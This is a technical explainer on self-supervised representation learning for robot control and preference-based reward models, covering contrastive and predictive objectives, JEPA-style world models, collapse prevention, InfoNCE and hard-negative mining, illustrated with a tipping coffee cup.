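The last task uses two altered copies of one image, made for example by cropping it, shifting it or changing its colours. One copy is the context and the other is the target. The usual loss is contrastive, which means it is low when their representations are similar to each other and different from those of other images' copies. The encoder therefore keeps information that the alterations leave unchanged and that distinguishes one image from another.

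Much of what the encoder keeps therefore depends on which alterations the designer chooses. Random colour changes remove the wall colour, which is convenient, but random rotations remove the tilt of the cup. Chen and colleagues met a similar problem when they trained policies to imitate experts. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, the average return fell from 940 with the original images to 730 when training also used altered ones. The right action depends on the finger's angle, so rotating the image changes which action is correct.

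The encoder keeps the film because it survives most alterations and makes nearly every image distinctive. The cup's fullness is a weak clue, because many other images also show a full cup. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in CoinRun, where an encoder trained to match views attended mainly to the background, whose outline shifts quickly as the player moves, and less to obstacles and gold. In the finger task, where the background hardly changes, the encoder attended mostly to the moving objects.

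### What happens to the cup, the wall and the film

The entries in this table are expectations based on the losses, not measurements. The forward dynamics row applies when the target is a representation and the system has a safeguard against collapse. The masked prediction row follows the method of Cai and colleagues.

| Task | Arm position | Tilt | Fullness | Wall colour | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
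| Reconstruction | Kept | Kept roughly | Usually lost | Kept | Kept, takes most of the capacity |
| Forward dynamics | Kept | Kept | Predictable but easily missed | Kept | Predictable part kept |
| Inverse dynamics | Kept | Kept | Can be dropped | Can be dropped | Can be dropped |
| Temporal distance | Kept | Kept if it changes regularly along the route | Can be dropped | Can be dropped | Kept if it serves as a clock |
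| Masked prediction | Kept | Kept | Can be dropped | Can be dropped | Kept |
| Matching two views | Kept | Kept unless the alterations include rotation | Usually lost | Kept unless the alterations include colour | Kept |

People care about fullness, yet no task reliably keeps it. Only inverse dynamics clearly gives the encoder no use for the film.

### Why prediction heads are often a single layer

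Like a large probe, a large *prediction head* (the network that makes the prediction) could work out the target from a tangled representation. The encoder could then store the tilt in a form that only the discarded head can decode. Many designs therefore use a single layer:

prediction = W · phi(o_t) + b

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, so each number in the target must be a weighted sum of the entries of phi, plus a constant. A reward of the form w · phi(s) is also a weighted sum of these entries, so it can only use concepts that are linearly readable from phi(s).

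Ivashkov and colleagues trained an encoder on forward dynamics alone, without a safeguard against collapse, in a simulation where an agent moves between two rooms. A linear probe for the agent's position scored 0.83, while a two-layer network scored 0.99. The encoder had kept the position information, but a weighted sum could not fully extract it. When they added inverse dynamics, both probes scored 1.00.

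Their inverse head had two layers, however, so a concept can become linearly readable without a single-layer head. A single layer also doesn't guarantee that the concept will be linearly readable, because it does this for the head's target, which may be a motor command or a set of pixels rather than the tilt.

An encoder can also represent a concept with more than one number. For a two-joint arm, the encoder of Ivashkov and colleagues arranged each joint angle around a circle, much as if it had stored the angle's sine and cosine. If an encoder represents the cup's tilt θ this way, a weighted sum plus a constant can produce 1 − cos θ, which is zero when the cup is upright and grows as it tips. That is enough for a reward that penalises tilting.

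### Combining tasks

Since each task drops something different, researchers often train one encoder on several. Each task gets its own head, and the total loss is a weighted sum:

total loss = λ₁ · loss₁ + λ₂ · loss₂ + …

The weights λ set the importance of each task. Combining the tasks does not guarantee that the encoder keeps everything it would keep if trained on each task separately, because the tasks share the entries of phi and one loss may penalise keeping information that another does not penalise, as forward dynamics did with the random dot.

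Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) made an early comparison in *Loss is its own Reward*. They pretrained networks for six Atari games and then trained them to play. In their forward dynamics task, the network had to find the one frame in a short sequence that the researchers had swapped for another. No single task was best in every game. Pretraining with a variational autoencoder mostly hurt, and in one game the final score was only 51% of the score without pretraining. A mixture of forward dynamics, inverse dynamics and reward prediction reached between 99% and 111% of the score without pretraining. But reward prediction needs the game's score, and a system that has yet to learn people's preferences has no equivalent.

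*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2021) combined three tasks that used no rewards from the environment. Each made the encoder keep the information needed for a different prediction. The first task was to predict the representations of several future states given the actions taken, and it scored each prediction by its angle to the actual representation. The second used a two-layer head to predict which action caused a given change. The third was to learn which action leads to a given goal soonest. The algorithm made goals by adding noise to the representations of states from elsewhere in the recordings, and it rewarded progress towards them. A network then learned to estimate the return of each action for a given goal. This return is related to temporal distance, since both depend on how quickly one state can lead to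 another. The total loss was the unweighted sum of the three tasks' losses.

The team pretrained on three million recorded steps for each of 26 Atari games. The system then had 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, to learn each game from its score. In the results below, 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player.

| Tasks in pretraining | Median score over 26 games |
|---|---|
| None | 0.343 |
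| Next state | 0.009 |
| Goals | 0.060 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.411 |
| Next state and goals | 0.029 |
| Goals and inverse dynamics | 0.512 |
| Next state and inverse dynamics | 0.629 |
| All three | 0.679 |

Pretraining without inverse dynamics was worse than no pretraining. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect collapse, since those encoders gave similar outputs for different states. Next-state prediction was nearly useless alone, but adding it to inverse dynamics raised the score from 0.411 to 0.629. It did so even though it made the representations less varied, an effect the team could not explain. The experiment measured how well the system learned to play from a known score, so it shows that the tasks complement each other but not how many preference labels they would save.

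Cai and colleagues later reached a median of 0.717 on the same benchmark with masked prediction alone, also using three million recorded steps per game. Their masked prediction task includes versions of forward and inverse dynamics. Bayesian REX, a 2020 method that learns rewards from ranked demonstrations, trains its encoder on four of the tasks above.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a shift from general image objectives to temporal and action-conditioned ones, and notes that a system can use different objectives at different stages of training. *DynaFLIP* combines its temporal loss with one for aligning several kinds of input and another for predicting three-dimensional motion from a single image. PLDM, a 2025 system for planning from reward-free recordings, combines forward and inverse dynamics with a penalty for abrupt changes between consecutive states and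 a rule that keeps the representations varied.

Ivashkov and colleagues use only forward and inverse dynamics, with a single weight to tune. They tested the result by planning movements towards a goal image in four simulated tasks. In the hardest, where a robot arm moves a cube, their system succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for a version that replaced inverse dynamics with a rule for keeping the representations spread out. The two did about equally well on the other three tasks.

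## Why is it hard to predict the next state when several are possible?

Suppose the arm bumps the cup, and the cup tips over to the left (−1) or to the right (+1) with equal chance. Nothing in the current image shows which it will be. A network trained on squared error has to output a single number y, and over many bumps its average loss is

½(y + 1)² + ½(y − 1)² = y² + 1

Suppose a cup is equally likely to fall left (y = −1) or right (y = +1), and a network is trained to predict y with squared error. Its average loss is lowest when it predicts y = 0, an upright cup, which never happens. Always predicting +1 would be right half the time but would double the loss from 1 to 2. If the cup fell right three times out of four, the best prediction would be 0.5, because the mean of the possible outcomes minimises squared error. In an image, each pixel gets its own mean, so the network draws two half-transparent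 cups on top of each other. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) gives this as the reason networks that make a single prediction per image produce blurry images.

With absolute error, the best prediction is instead the median. If the cup falls to the right three times out of four, the median is +1, which is a real outcome but gives no sign that the cup might fall to the left.

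Label-free pretraining discards its predictions, so a blurry prediction matters only because it harms the encoder. If the target is the signed tilt, for example, the best prediction is 0 both for the bumped cup and for a cup that stands firmly and stays upright. Recording which cup is about to fall therefore does nothing to lower the loss.

### Outcomes that fit on a list

When there are only a few outcomes, the network can output a score for each. A *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by extending the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to any number. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred. For the bumped cup, the average loss is lowest (ln 2, or 0.69) when the probabilities are 50% and 50%. If "upright" is a third outcome, the network must output different probabilities for the firm cup and the bumped one, so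 the encoder has to tell them apart.

Language models predict the next word by giving a score to every word in their vocabulary. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (LeCun and Misra, 2021) uses the example of a missing word that could be "lion" or "cheetah". A model can give both a high score and nearly all others a low one. There are too many possible hundred-word passages to list, but the model can predict a passage one word at a time.

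There are too many possible images to list. An 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has 256^7,056 possible values, a number with 16,993 digits. LeCun and Misra concluded that researchers might never find a suitable way to represent probabilities over all possible video frames.

### Generating the next image

Generative models don't need the list because they produce one possible image at a time. In the formulas below, x is the current observation and y is the next one. The formulas omit the motor command for brevity.

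One approach gives the predictor an extra input z, a *latent variable*, for whatever the current image does not reveal. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a car approaching a fork in the road, where z is 0 if the car turns left and 1 if it turns right. Each value of z leads to one sharp prediction, and the probability of an outcome is a sum over all values:

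p(y | x) = Σ p(z) · p(y | x, z)

The recordings don't contain z, and if z has many entries the sum has too many terms to compute. A variational model therefore adds a network q, which receives both x and y and guesses z. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability:

ln p(y | x) ≥ E[ln p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over values of z drawn from q. As in the variational autoencoder, the KL term penalizes information, in this case what z gives the predictor about the outcome. For the bumped cup, q can infer the direction of the fall from y with certainty. The first term is then ln 1 = 0 and the KL term is ln 2, so the bound is −ln 2 = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, which equals the true value.

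The difficulty is limiting how much information z contains. LeCun points out that if z has as many entries as the target, the predictor can copy z to its output and ignore the current state, so the encoder learns nothing. Multiplying the KL term by a larger weight β prevents this, but too large a weight makes the predictor output averages again. With squared error, encoding the direction of the fall in z lowers the error from 1 to 0 but adds a penalty of 0.69β, so it reduces the total loss only if β is below about 1.44. In 2021, LeCun and Misra saw no perfect recipe for limiting z.

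Another approach makes images resemble text. A separate network, the tokenizer, turns the image into a short sequence of codes from a fixed dictionary, and the model predicts the codes one after another:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor is a softmax. With 64 codes from a dictionary of 512, the model computes 64 lists of 512 probabilities and never has to list the 512^64 possible images. Once it has sampled a code for a cup leaning left, the later codes can match it, so the picture is consistent. IRIS, one of the game simulators that *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) mentions, works like this. The drawbacks are that the model needs one prediction step per code and that a tokenizer trained by reconstruction may have lost the coffee before prediction begins.

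A *diffusion model* adds random noise to the true next image and trains a network D to remove it:

loss = ‖D(y + σε, σ, x) − y‖²

ε is noise with a spread of 1, and σ sets its strength. The loss is still squared error, so D still outputs an average, but only over the outcomes that fit the noisy image. For the bumped cup, the best output for a noisy value v is tanh(v/σ²). If v is 0.5, this gives 0.12 when σ is 2 and 0.96 when σ is 0.5. Generation starts from pure noise and lowers σ in many small steps, moving the sample towards D's output each time. A sample that starts slightly to the right ends at +1, and half of all samples end on each side. Each prediction takes a lot of compute because the network has to run at every step.

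Such models now generate sharp video, so the doubts of 2021 have not held up for producing possible futures. But for preference learning, generating pixels has the same problem as reconstruction, because it gives the film more weight than the coffee.

### Scoring an image instead of generating it

LeCun and Misra proposed to give up on probabilities. An *energy-based model* takes the current image and a proposed next image and outputs a single number, the energy F(x, y), which is low if the second could follow the first. For the bumped cup, F = (y² − 1)² would do. It is 0 for a fall in either direction and 1 for the upright cup in between. Energies can be turned into probabilities with

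P(y | x) = exp(−F(x, y)) / ∫ exp(−F(x, y′)) dy′

The Bradley-Terry model is the same formula with the negative return as the energy and only two candidates in the denominator. For images, the denominator is an integral over every possible image, which is infeasible to compute. Picking the best of several candidates requires only their energies. But as *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* notes, energies come in arbitrary units, so it is hard to read uncertainty from them or to compare two separately trained models.

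Training must also do more than give the recorded pairs low energy, since a function that is 0 everywhere does that. Contrastive learning raises the energy of wrong candidates. LeCun argues against it because it may need exponentially more candidates as the number of dimensions grows, and he prefers penalties that limit how many outcomes can have low energy. In practice, contrastive losses have done better than this worst case suggests. *Representation Matters* (Yang and Nachum, 2021) pretrained encoders for four simulated walking robots on a wide range of tasks. In the most successful group of tasks, the encoder learned by predicting parts of a segment from other parts, with a contrastive loss for states.

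### Predicting the representation

LeCun's own proposal, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* or JEPA, is forward dynamics with a representation as the target and an optional latent variable. Its energy is the prediction error:

F(x, y) = min over z of ‖T(phi(x), z) − phi(y)‖²

The architecture can allow for several outcomes in two ways. The predictor can produce a different prediction for each value of z, or the encoder can map all the outcomes to the same representation. In the example with the car, the encoder leaves out the trees along the road, so the predictor doesn't have to predict how their leaves will move.

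Most current systems use only the second way. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2, both described below, make a single prediction without z. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions a variational JEPA that represents several futures, but so far only theory and toy experiments support it.

Without z, the best prediction is still the average of the possible outcomes. If phi records the direction of the fall as −1 or +1, that average is 0 and the error is still 1. But the target, unlike a pixel, can change during training, so the encoder can reduce the error to zero by no longer recording the direction. Discarding unpredictable details in this way is useful for random flicker in the film but dangerous for a spill, which may be just as hard to predict.

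The same pressure pushes the encoder towards collapse, since multiplying every representation by 0.1 cuts the squared error by a factor of 100. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly the same representation, from dimensional collapse, where the representations vary in only a few directions. Dimensional collapse is harder to spot, since the encoder may still track the arm but not the tilt of the cup.

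### How training avoids collapse

The oldest remedies change how training reaches a solution. In a *stop-gradient*, training treats the target phi(y) as a fixed number, so it can move the prediction towards the target but not the target towards the prediction. A *target network* adds a second, slower copy of the encoder to compute the targets. After each update, the copy's weights θ′ move a little towards the encoder's weights θ:

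θ′ ← m · θ′ + (1 − m) · θ

With m = 0.99, the copy takes 69 updates to close half the gap between it and the encoder. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, so these methods work only because training usually doesn't reach that solution. Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind these methods is limited and that in general they do not minimise any well-defined objective. The methods can also fail partially. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, Hu (2026) trained a model of a falling pole with a target network, and its 32-entry representation had an effective dimension of only 1.6.

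Another family of remedies changes the loss itself, so that collapse is no longer a minimum. VICReg, a method from 2022, adds two penalties computed over a batch of examples:

loss = prediction error + μ · Σ max(0, 1 − spread of entry i) + ν · Σ (covariance of entries i and j)²

The first penalty applies to any entry whose standard deviation falls below 1, which prevents the encoder from producing the same output for every input. Without the second penalty, the encoder could satisfy the first by storing the arm's position in every entry. PLDM builds on VICReg, but its loss has seven terms, and Maes and colleagues found its training noisy.

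LeJEPA replaces these penalties with one, SIGReg, which pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. It projects a batch onto many random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun chose this shape because the encoder must serve tasks that nobody has specified yet. A reward learner is in a similar position before its first label. They prove that if a representation varies more in some directions than in others, a regularised linear probe will have a larger bias on at least one task than it would with equal spread. On the ImageNet image collection, a linear classifier on their frozen encoder reached 79% accuracy.

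In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) dispute both the penalty and its aim. They constructed batches of 256 representations, with 64 entries each, that varied in only 32 directions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of these batches as properly spread out. More random directions didn't help, though larger batches did. They also argue that the proof concerns the worst possible task, while real tasks have structure and may benefit from an uneven spread. Their replacement, PolarReg, matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through ImageNet, and ended 1.8 points higher in accuracy.

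Even a perfect safeguard against collapse guarantees only that the representation varies. It could vary with the arm's position, the wall colour and the slower parts of the film, and still leave out the coffee. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports such a failure, called "physical representation laziness". SIGReg prevented collapse, but the encoder omitted physical information needed for planning. Also training the encoder on known physical quantities improved the results, especially with little data, but someone has to supply those quantities.

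### Results on control in 2025 and 2026

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder to predict the representations of masked patches in more than a million hours of internet video, using a stop-gradient and a target network. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, without rewards or success labels. To choose a movement, a planner runs many commands through the predictor and selects the one whose predicted representation is closest to that of a goal image.

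The table compares this system with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations. The success rates are averages over two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
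| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The same team also planned with Cosmos, a video diffusion model that they had fine-tuned on robot recordings. In one of the laboratories, Cosmos never succeeded in picking up and placing the cup, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. These results support predicting representations as a way to reduce computation. They are weaker evidence that it is more accurate, since the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. V-JEPA 2 was also helped by two intermediate goal images for picking and placing, and by a camera position that the team chose after trying several by hand.

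LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains its encoder and predictor together using only the prediction error and SIGReg. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a frozen pretrained encoder, and is better at pushing a block into place. It does worse than DINO-WM on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. They suspect that such a simple scene doesn't vary in enough independent ways for its representations to spread across many dimensions.

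Probes of the representation give a more direct indication of what a reward model could use. In the block-pushing task, a linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the agent's position and 0.90 with the block's angle. In another task, images decoded from the representation showed the overall scene but not the gripper's exact angle. Prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object suddenly changed colour. This weaker response to colour is less of a concern for a wall than for coffee, which a camera may register only as a dark patch in a cup.

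Others have adopted the method quickly. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses LeWorldModel's loss in a robot planner, and *LeWAM* (2026) also trains the model to generate actions. Even though nothing is reconstructed, the encoder can keep details that don't affect the next state. Wall colour, for example, doesn't affect the next state, but it is perfectly predictable and differs between rooms, so encoding it is an easy way to satisfy SIGReg. The first paper therefore overstates the effect of avoiding reconstruction when it says that the encoder keeps only what affects the next state.

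Hu's experiments come closest to the example of the cup and the laptop. In a simulation with 32-by-32-pixel images, a hard push tips a cup over 80% of the time. The cup then lies in a puddle and no action has any effect. Hu trained encoders on 50,000 random steps and tested whether irreversible steps, such as the cup tipping over, covered a longer distance in the representation than other steps. The score is the chance that a random irreversible step is longer than a random other step, so 0.5 is guessing. A target network scored 0.92, VICReg 0.72 and LeWorldModel 0.58.

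All three planned well when the goal was three steps away. When it was 40 steps away, they failed in 38% to 52% of trials, mostly by tipping the cup. Replacing the learned predictor with the true physics barely helped LeWorldModel and VICReg, which still failed 54% and 46% of the time. The failures therefore came from the distances in the representation rather than from the predictions. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, likewise found that reshaping the representation led to better planning than LeWorldModel's.

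Hu's alternative, Sense, trains the encoder to pick out which of many states came later in the same trip, using a distance that can be short in one direction and long in the other. Since no fallen cup stands up again in the data, the distance from fallen to upright becomes very long. Sense scored 1.00 on the test above and never failed at 40 steps. However, some irreversible changes, such as pouring coffee for a guest, aren't bad.

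### What a reward learner needs

All these systems plan towards a goal image, so they depend on raw distances in the representation. A reward model depends less on these distances, because it can learn to put a large weight on an entry that hardly contributes to them. LeWorldModel's poor score for tipped cups therefore doesn't prove that a reward model trained on preference labels would fail to distinguish them from upright ones.

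A reward model also doesn't need forecasts to score a recording, since by then the cup has either fallen or not. It needs them only if the system plans ahead and has to score states that haven't happened yet. For a reward that is a weighted sum, the average prediction is then exactly what it needs:

average of w · phi(s′) = w · (average of phi(s′))

The entries of phi determine whether the average is informative. The table again uses the firm cup, which stays upright, and the bumped cup, which falls left or right with equal probability. One person dislikes any fall, while another dislikes only falls to the left, where the laptop is.

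| Entries of phi | Average for the firm cup | Average for the bumped cup | Rewards that a weighted sum can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed tilt (−1, 0 or +1) | 0 | 0 | Neither person's |
| Fallen (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 | Only that of the person who dislikes any fall |
| Fallen left, fallen right (0 or 1 each) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Both |

With the entries in the last row, the average contains the probability of each outcome, just like the softmax. Even a rule such as "keep the chance of coffee on the laptop below 1%" needs only the mean of one entry. But the average isn't enough for a flexible head. If the head has learned the reward −tilt² from the signed tilt, it gives the average prediction of 0 a reward of 0, although the true average reward is −1. The system then has to generate several possible outcomes, score each one and average the scores.

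So the full distribution over images is rarely necessary, but the encoder must keep the features on which outcomes differ in value. Training by prediction in representation space may cause it to drop these features when they are hard to predict. It may still keep them because they often become predictable after the event. A cup that has fallen to the left stays there, so an encoder that records the direction makes one large prediction error at the moment of the fall and almost none in later frames. This works only if the recordings continue after the accident. A laboratory that stops the camera whenever something spills removes the frames from which an encoder could most easily learn to represent spills. In Hu's data, the simulation ran for about seven more steps on average before it reset a fallen cup.

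## Where do useful negative examples come from?

Contrastive learning encodes the current observation x and K candidates for the next one, and trains the encoder to identify the candidate that actually followed. The other candidates, called negatives, come from elsewhere in the data. The encoder no longer has to average the bumped cup's possible falls, so a fall to the left and a fall to the right can both score well. A constant encoder does no better than chance. What the encoder learns about the cup depends on the negatives. If they all show different rooms, it can pick the right candidate by wall colour alone, without learning anything about the cup.

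### The InfoNCE loss

The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). A network gives each candidate a score f(x, y), for example the dot product of phi(x) and phi(y). With y₁ as the true partner,

loss = −ln( exp(f(x, y₁)) / Σ exp(f(x, y_j)) )

where the sum runs over all K candidates. The fraction is a softmax.

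The loss is lowest when the softmax gives each candidate its actual probability of being the partner. Let p(y | x) be the probability that y follows x, and p(y) the probability of drawing y at random from the data. If candidate i is the partner, it came from p(y | x) and all the others came from p(y). By Bayes' rule,

P(i is the partner) = p(y_i | x) · Π_{j≠i} p(y_j) / Σ_k [ p(y_k | x) · Π_{j≠k} p(y_j) ]

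Dividing the top and bottom by the product of all the p(y_j) leaves

P(i is the partner) = [p(y_i | x) / p(y_i)] / Σ_k [p(y_k | x) / p(y_k)]

This has the same form as the softmax, so the best score is

f*(x, y) = ln( p(y | x) / p(y) ) + c(x)

The term c(x) is arbitrary because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the softmax unchanged. The number of negatives does not affect the best score.

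Suppose 1% of all frames show the cup on its left side, 1% on its right side and 98% upright. Just after the bump, each fall has a probability of 50%, so both get a score of ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9, while "upright" scores very low. For the cup that stands firmly, "upright" scores higher than either fall. The encoder therefore has to distinguish the two cups, which squared error on the signed tilt did not require.

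Learning the ratio also means the network doesn't have to model the whole image. If the parts of an image vary independently, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term for each part. Random flicker on the television is as likely after x as at any other time, so its ratio is 1 and its term is 0. A generative model would have to describe the flicker pixel by pixel. As van den Oord and colleagues point out, an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label that picks one of 1,024 categories contains only 10. Training only needs samples from p(y | x) and p(y), which can be drawn from the recordings, so it never computes either probability.

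Predictable parts add to the score. If the data contain 16 equally common wall colours, the right colour adds ln 16 = 2.77. If the cup is full on half of the trips, the right fullness adds ln 2 = 0.69.

### What K candidates can certify

The average of ln(p(y | x) / p(y)) over true pairs is the *mutual information* of x and y, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that

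mutual information ≥ ln K − loss

The loss cannot fall below 0, so with K candidates it can establish at most ln K nats of shared information. For K = 256 that is 5.55 nats, however much the two images share. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues proved a tighter limit in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025). If the true value is 2 bits, the loss can establish at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. According to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), natural images probably share more than ln K nats in most cases.

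Other features can use up this limit, leaving the encoder little to gain from recording how full the cup is. Suppose the film has 1,000 recognisable scenes, all equally common, and the partner is the next frame, which shows the same scene. An encoder that records nothing has a loss of 5.55. Recording only the scene reduces the loss to about 0.17, because the other candidates rarely show the same scene. Recording fullness as well lowers it by only another 0.08, compared with 0.69 if the encoder recorded nothing else.

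A more accurate estimate of mutual information doesn't solve this. Ryu and colleagues changed the loss so that it estimated mutual information well, and found that the resulting representations were no better for later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning works because it learns the ratio p(y | x) / p(y) in a structured form, whether or not it estimates mutual information accurately.

### One hard negative against 255 easy ones

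Suppose the true partner has a score of 4 and each of 255 negatives has a score of −4. The softmax gives the partner

exp(4) / (exp(4) + 255 · exp(−4)) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 4.7) = 92%

The loss is only 0.08, so there is little left to learn from these candidates. A hard negative with a score of 3.5, perhaps a frame from the same trip in which the cup tilts a little more, would add exp(3.5) = 33.1 to the denominator. The partner's probability would then fall to 54.6 / 92.4 = 59%, and the loss would rise to 0.53.

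Training lowers each negative's score with a gradient equal in size to that negative's softmax probability. The hard negative gets 36% of the probability and the 255 easy ones share 5%, so the hard negative accounts for about 88% of the total gradient on the negatives' scores. To lower its score, the encoder has to represent the difference in tilt, which the easy negatives barely required.

### Random batches, stored queues and reweighting

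Taking negatives from the training batch requires the least computation. SimCLR, a 2020 method for matching two views of an image, uses the partners of the other examples in the batch as negatives. A batch of 256 pairs contains 65,280 wrong combinations, but the encoder processes only 512 images. MoCo, from the same period, keeps a store of representations from earlier batches, so it can compare each image with many more negatives than fit in one batch.

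Most negative examples are easy to tell apart from the correct match, so some methods search for harder ones. The review *Text Transformations in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes ANCE, which searches the entire dataset for the closest wrong candidates, and MoCHi, which blends the hardest existing negatives to create artificial ones.

*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) emphasises hard negatives without searching for them. It keeps the random batch but multiplies each negative's contribution by a weight proportional to exp(β · score). In the example above, raising β from 0, where all negatives have the same weight, to 1 would increase the hard negative's share of the sum over negatives from 88% to 99.99%. The change adds two lines of code and no noticeable computation.

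The method was tested on image collections by training a linear classifier on the finished representation. With 510 negatives per image, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher than SimCLR's on STL10 and 3 points higher on CIFAR100. On tinyImageNet, it rose from 53.4% to 57.0%. On CIFAR10, the method gave a slight gain with few negatives and none with more. Training was also faster. On STL10, the method needed 60 passes through the data to match the accuracy SimCLR reached in 400.

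### False negatives

Raising β further did not keep improving the results. Robinson and colleagues blame *false negatives*, candidates that the loss treats as wrong even though they match the true partner in every way that matters. For the cup, a false negative could be a frame from another trip with the same arm position, tilt and fullness but a different wall colour. The encoder can lower that frame's score only by using the wall colour or the film it came from, so each false negative trains the encoder to keep irrelevant information.

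Mining for hard negatives raises the share of false negatives, because false negatives resemble the partner by definition. Suppose 100 of 10,000 random candidates are false negatives and all 100 score above 3, as do 100 of the other 9,900. A candidate drawn at random is then a false negative 1% of the time, but one drawn from those scoring above 3 is a false negative half the time.

An experiment by Robinson and colleagues supports this explanation. When they used class labels to choose true partners, accuracy rose with β until it levelled off. Their correction estimates how much false negatives add to the sum and subtracts that amount. To do this, it needs samples of what false negatives look like, which true partners from the same class provide. Without labels, the only samples are altered copies of the image itself, so the correction is incomplete. On STL10, reweighting combined with the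 correction did better than either alone.

The correction also requires a value for the share of negatives that are false. Robinson and colleagues either tune this value or estimate it from labelled data. For the robot arm, the share isn't well defined before anyone has expressed a preference, because whether two frames match in every way that matters depends on what people care about.

An environment's responses can sometimes show which candidates are wrong. *CWM* (2026) trains a model to recognise feasible actions in ScienceWorld, a simulator that accepts text commands. Its easy negatives are actions that changed nothing, such as pushing an immovable object, and its medium ones are commands that the simulator rejected. The hard ones are actions that suit a different task, such as heating water when the task is to cool it. The simulator's responses confirm that the easy and medium negatives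 are wrong, but there is no such confirmation for the hard ones.

### Reaching goals without a reward

Contrastive scores can also control a robot directly. In the method of Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, x is a state s together with an action a, and the partner is a state that the robot reached later in the same trajectory. The number of steps between them is random, with short gaps more likely than long ones. Negatives are later states from random points in the data. The loss judges each pair separately as real or random, and the best score for a goal g is

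f*(s, a, g) = ln( p(g | s, a) / p(g) )

The denominator is the same for every action, so the policy can simply choose the action with the highest score. This is the action that makes the goal most likely, with nearer times counting more. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that exp(f*) equals the expected return for a reward earned by reaching g, up to a factor that depends only on g.

The first version of this method was hard to train on images, so in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) looked for design choices that made it reliable. In a simulated drawer task, a small three-layer image network succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger ResNet-18, probably because the larger network overfitted. Starting the last layer with weights below 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁴ kept all representations close together early in training and raised success from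 33% to 82%. The team also normalised the layers and cropped the images at random. They used batches of 2,048 because the number of negative pairs grows with the square of the batch size.

The resulting method matched or beat every method it was compared with on four of five simulated tasks. On the fifth, pushing a block and closing a drawer, it did worse than two of the other methods, perhaps because the block hid the drawer's handle. The team then trained it on existing recordings from a real robot arm and gave it a goal image for each task. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at each of two harder tasks, moving a spoon and pushing a can, while the two comparison methods made no progress.

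Hard negatives may explain part of this result. Zheng and colleagues describe an *arm matching problem*, in which a robot moves its arm to the position in the goal image but leaves the object where it was. An image of this failure is a hard negative. In one such case, a competing method gave the state almost as high a value as success, while theirs gave it a low one. But the methods differ in more than their use of negatives, so the comparison does not show that negatives caused the difference.

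### Negatives from the same trajectory

Hard negatives can also be chosen by time. Echchahed and Castro describe methods that treat nearby moments as partners and distant ones as negatives. They warn that learning stalls if the negatives are too easy and suffers if they are too hard. A frame from a tenth of a second after the partner is almost certainly a false negative. A frame from ten seconds later shows the same room and cup, so the encoder has to use what has moved to tell the frames apart.

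Van den Oord and colleagues compared sources of negative examples in 2018, using 100 hours of speech by 251 people. An encoder learned to pick out what came next in a short stretch of audio. A linear classifier then used the encoder's representation to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken.

| Where the negatives came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All speakers, including the current stretch of audio | 64.6% |
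| All speakers, excluding the current stretch | 57.3% |
| The same speaker, including the current stretch | 65.5% |
| The same speaker, excluding the current stretch | 64.6% |
| Only the current stretch | 65.2% |

Accuracy was lowest when a speaker's voice was the most useful clue for finding the partner. A voice stays the same throughout a recording, as the wall colour does during a trip.

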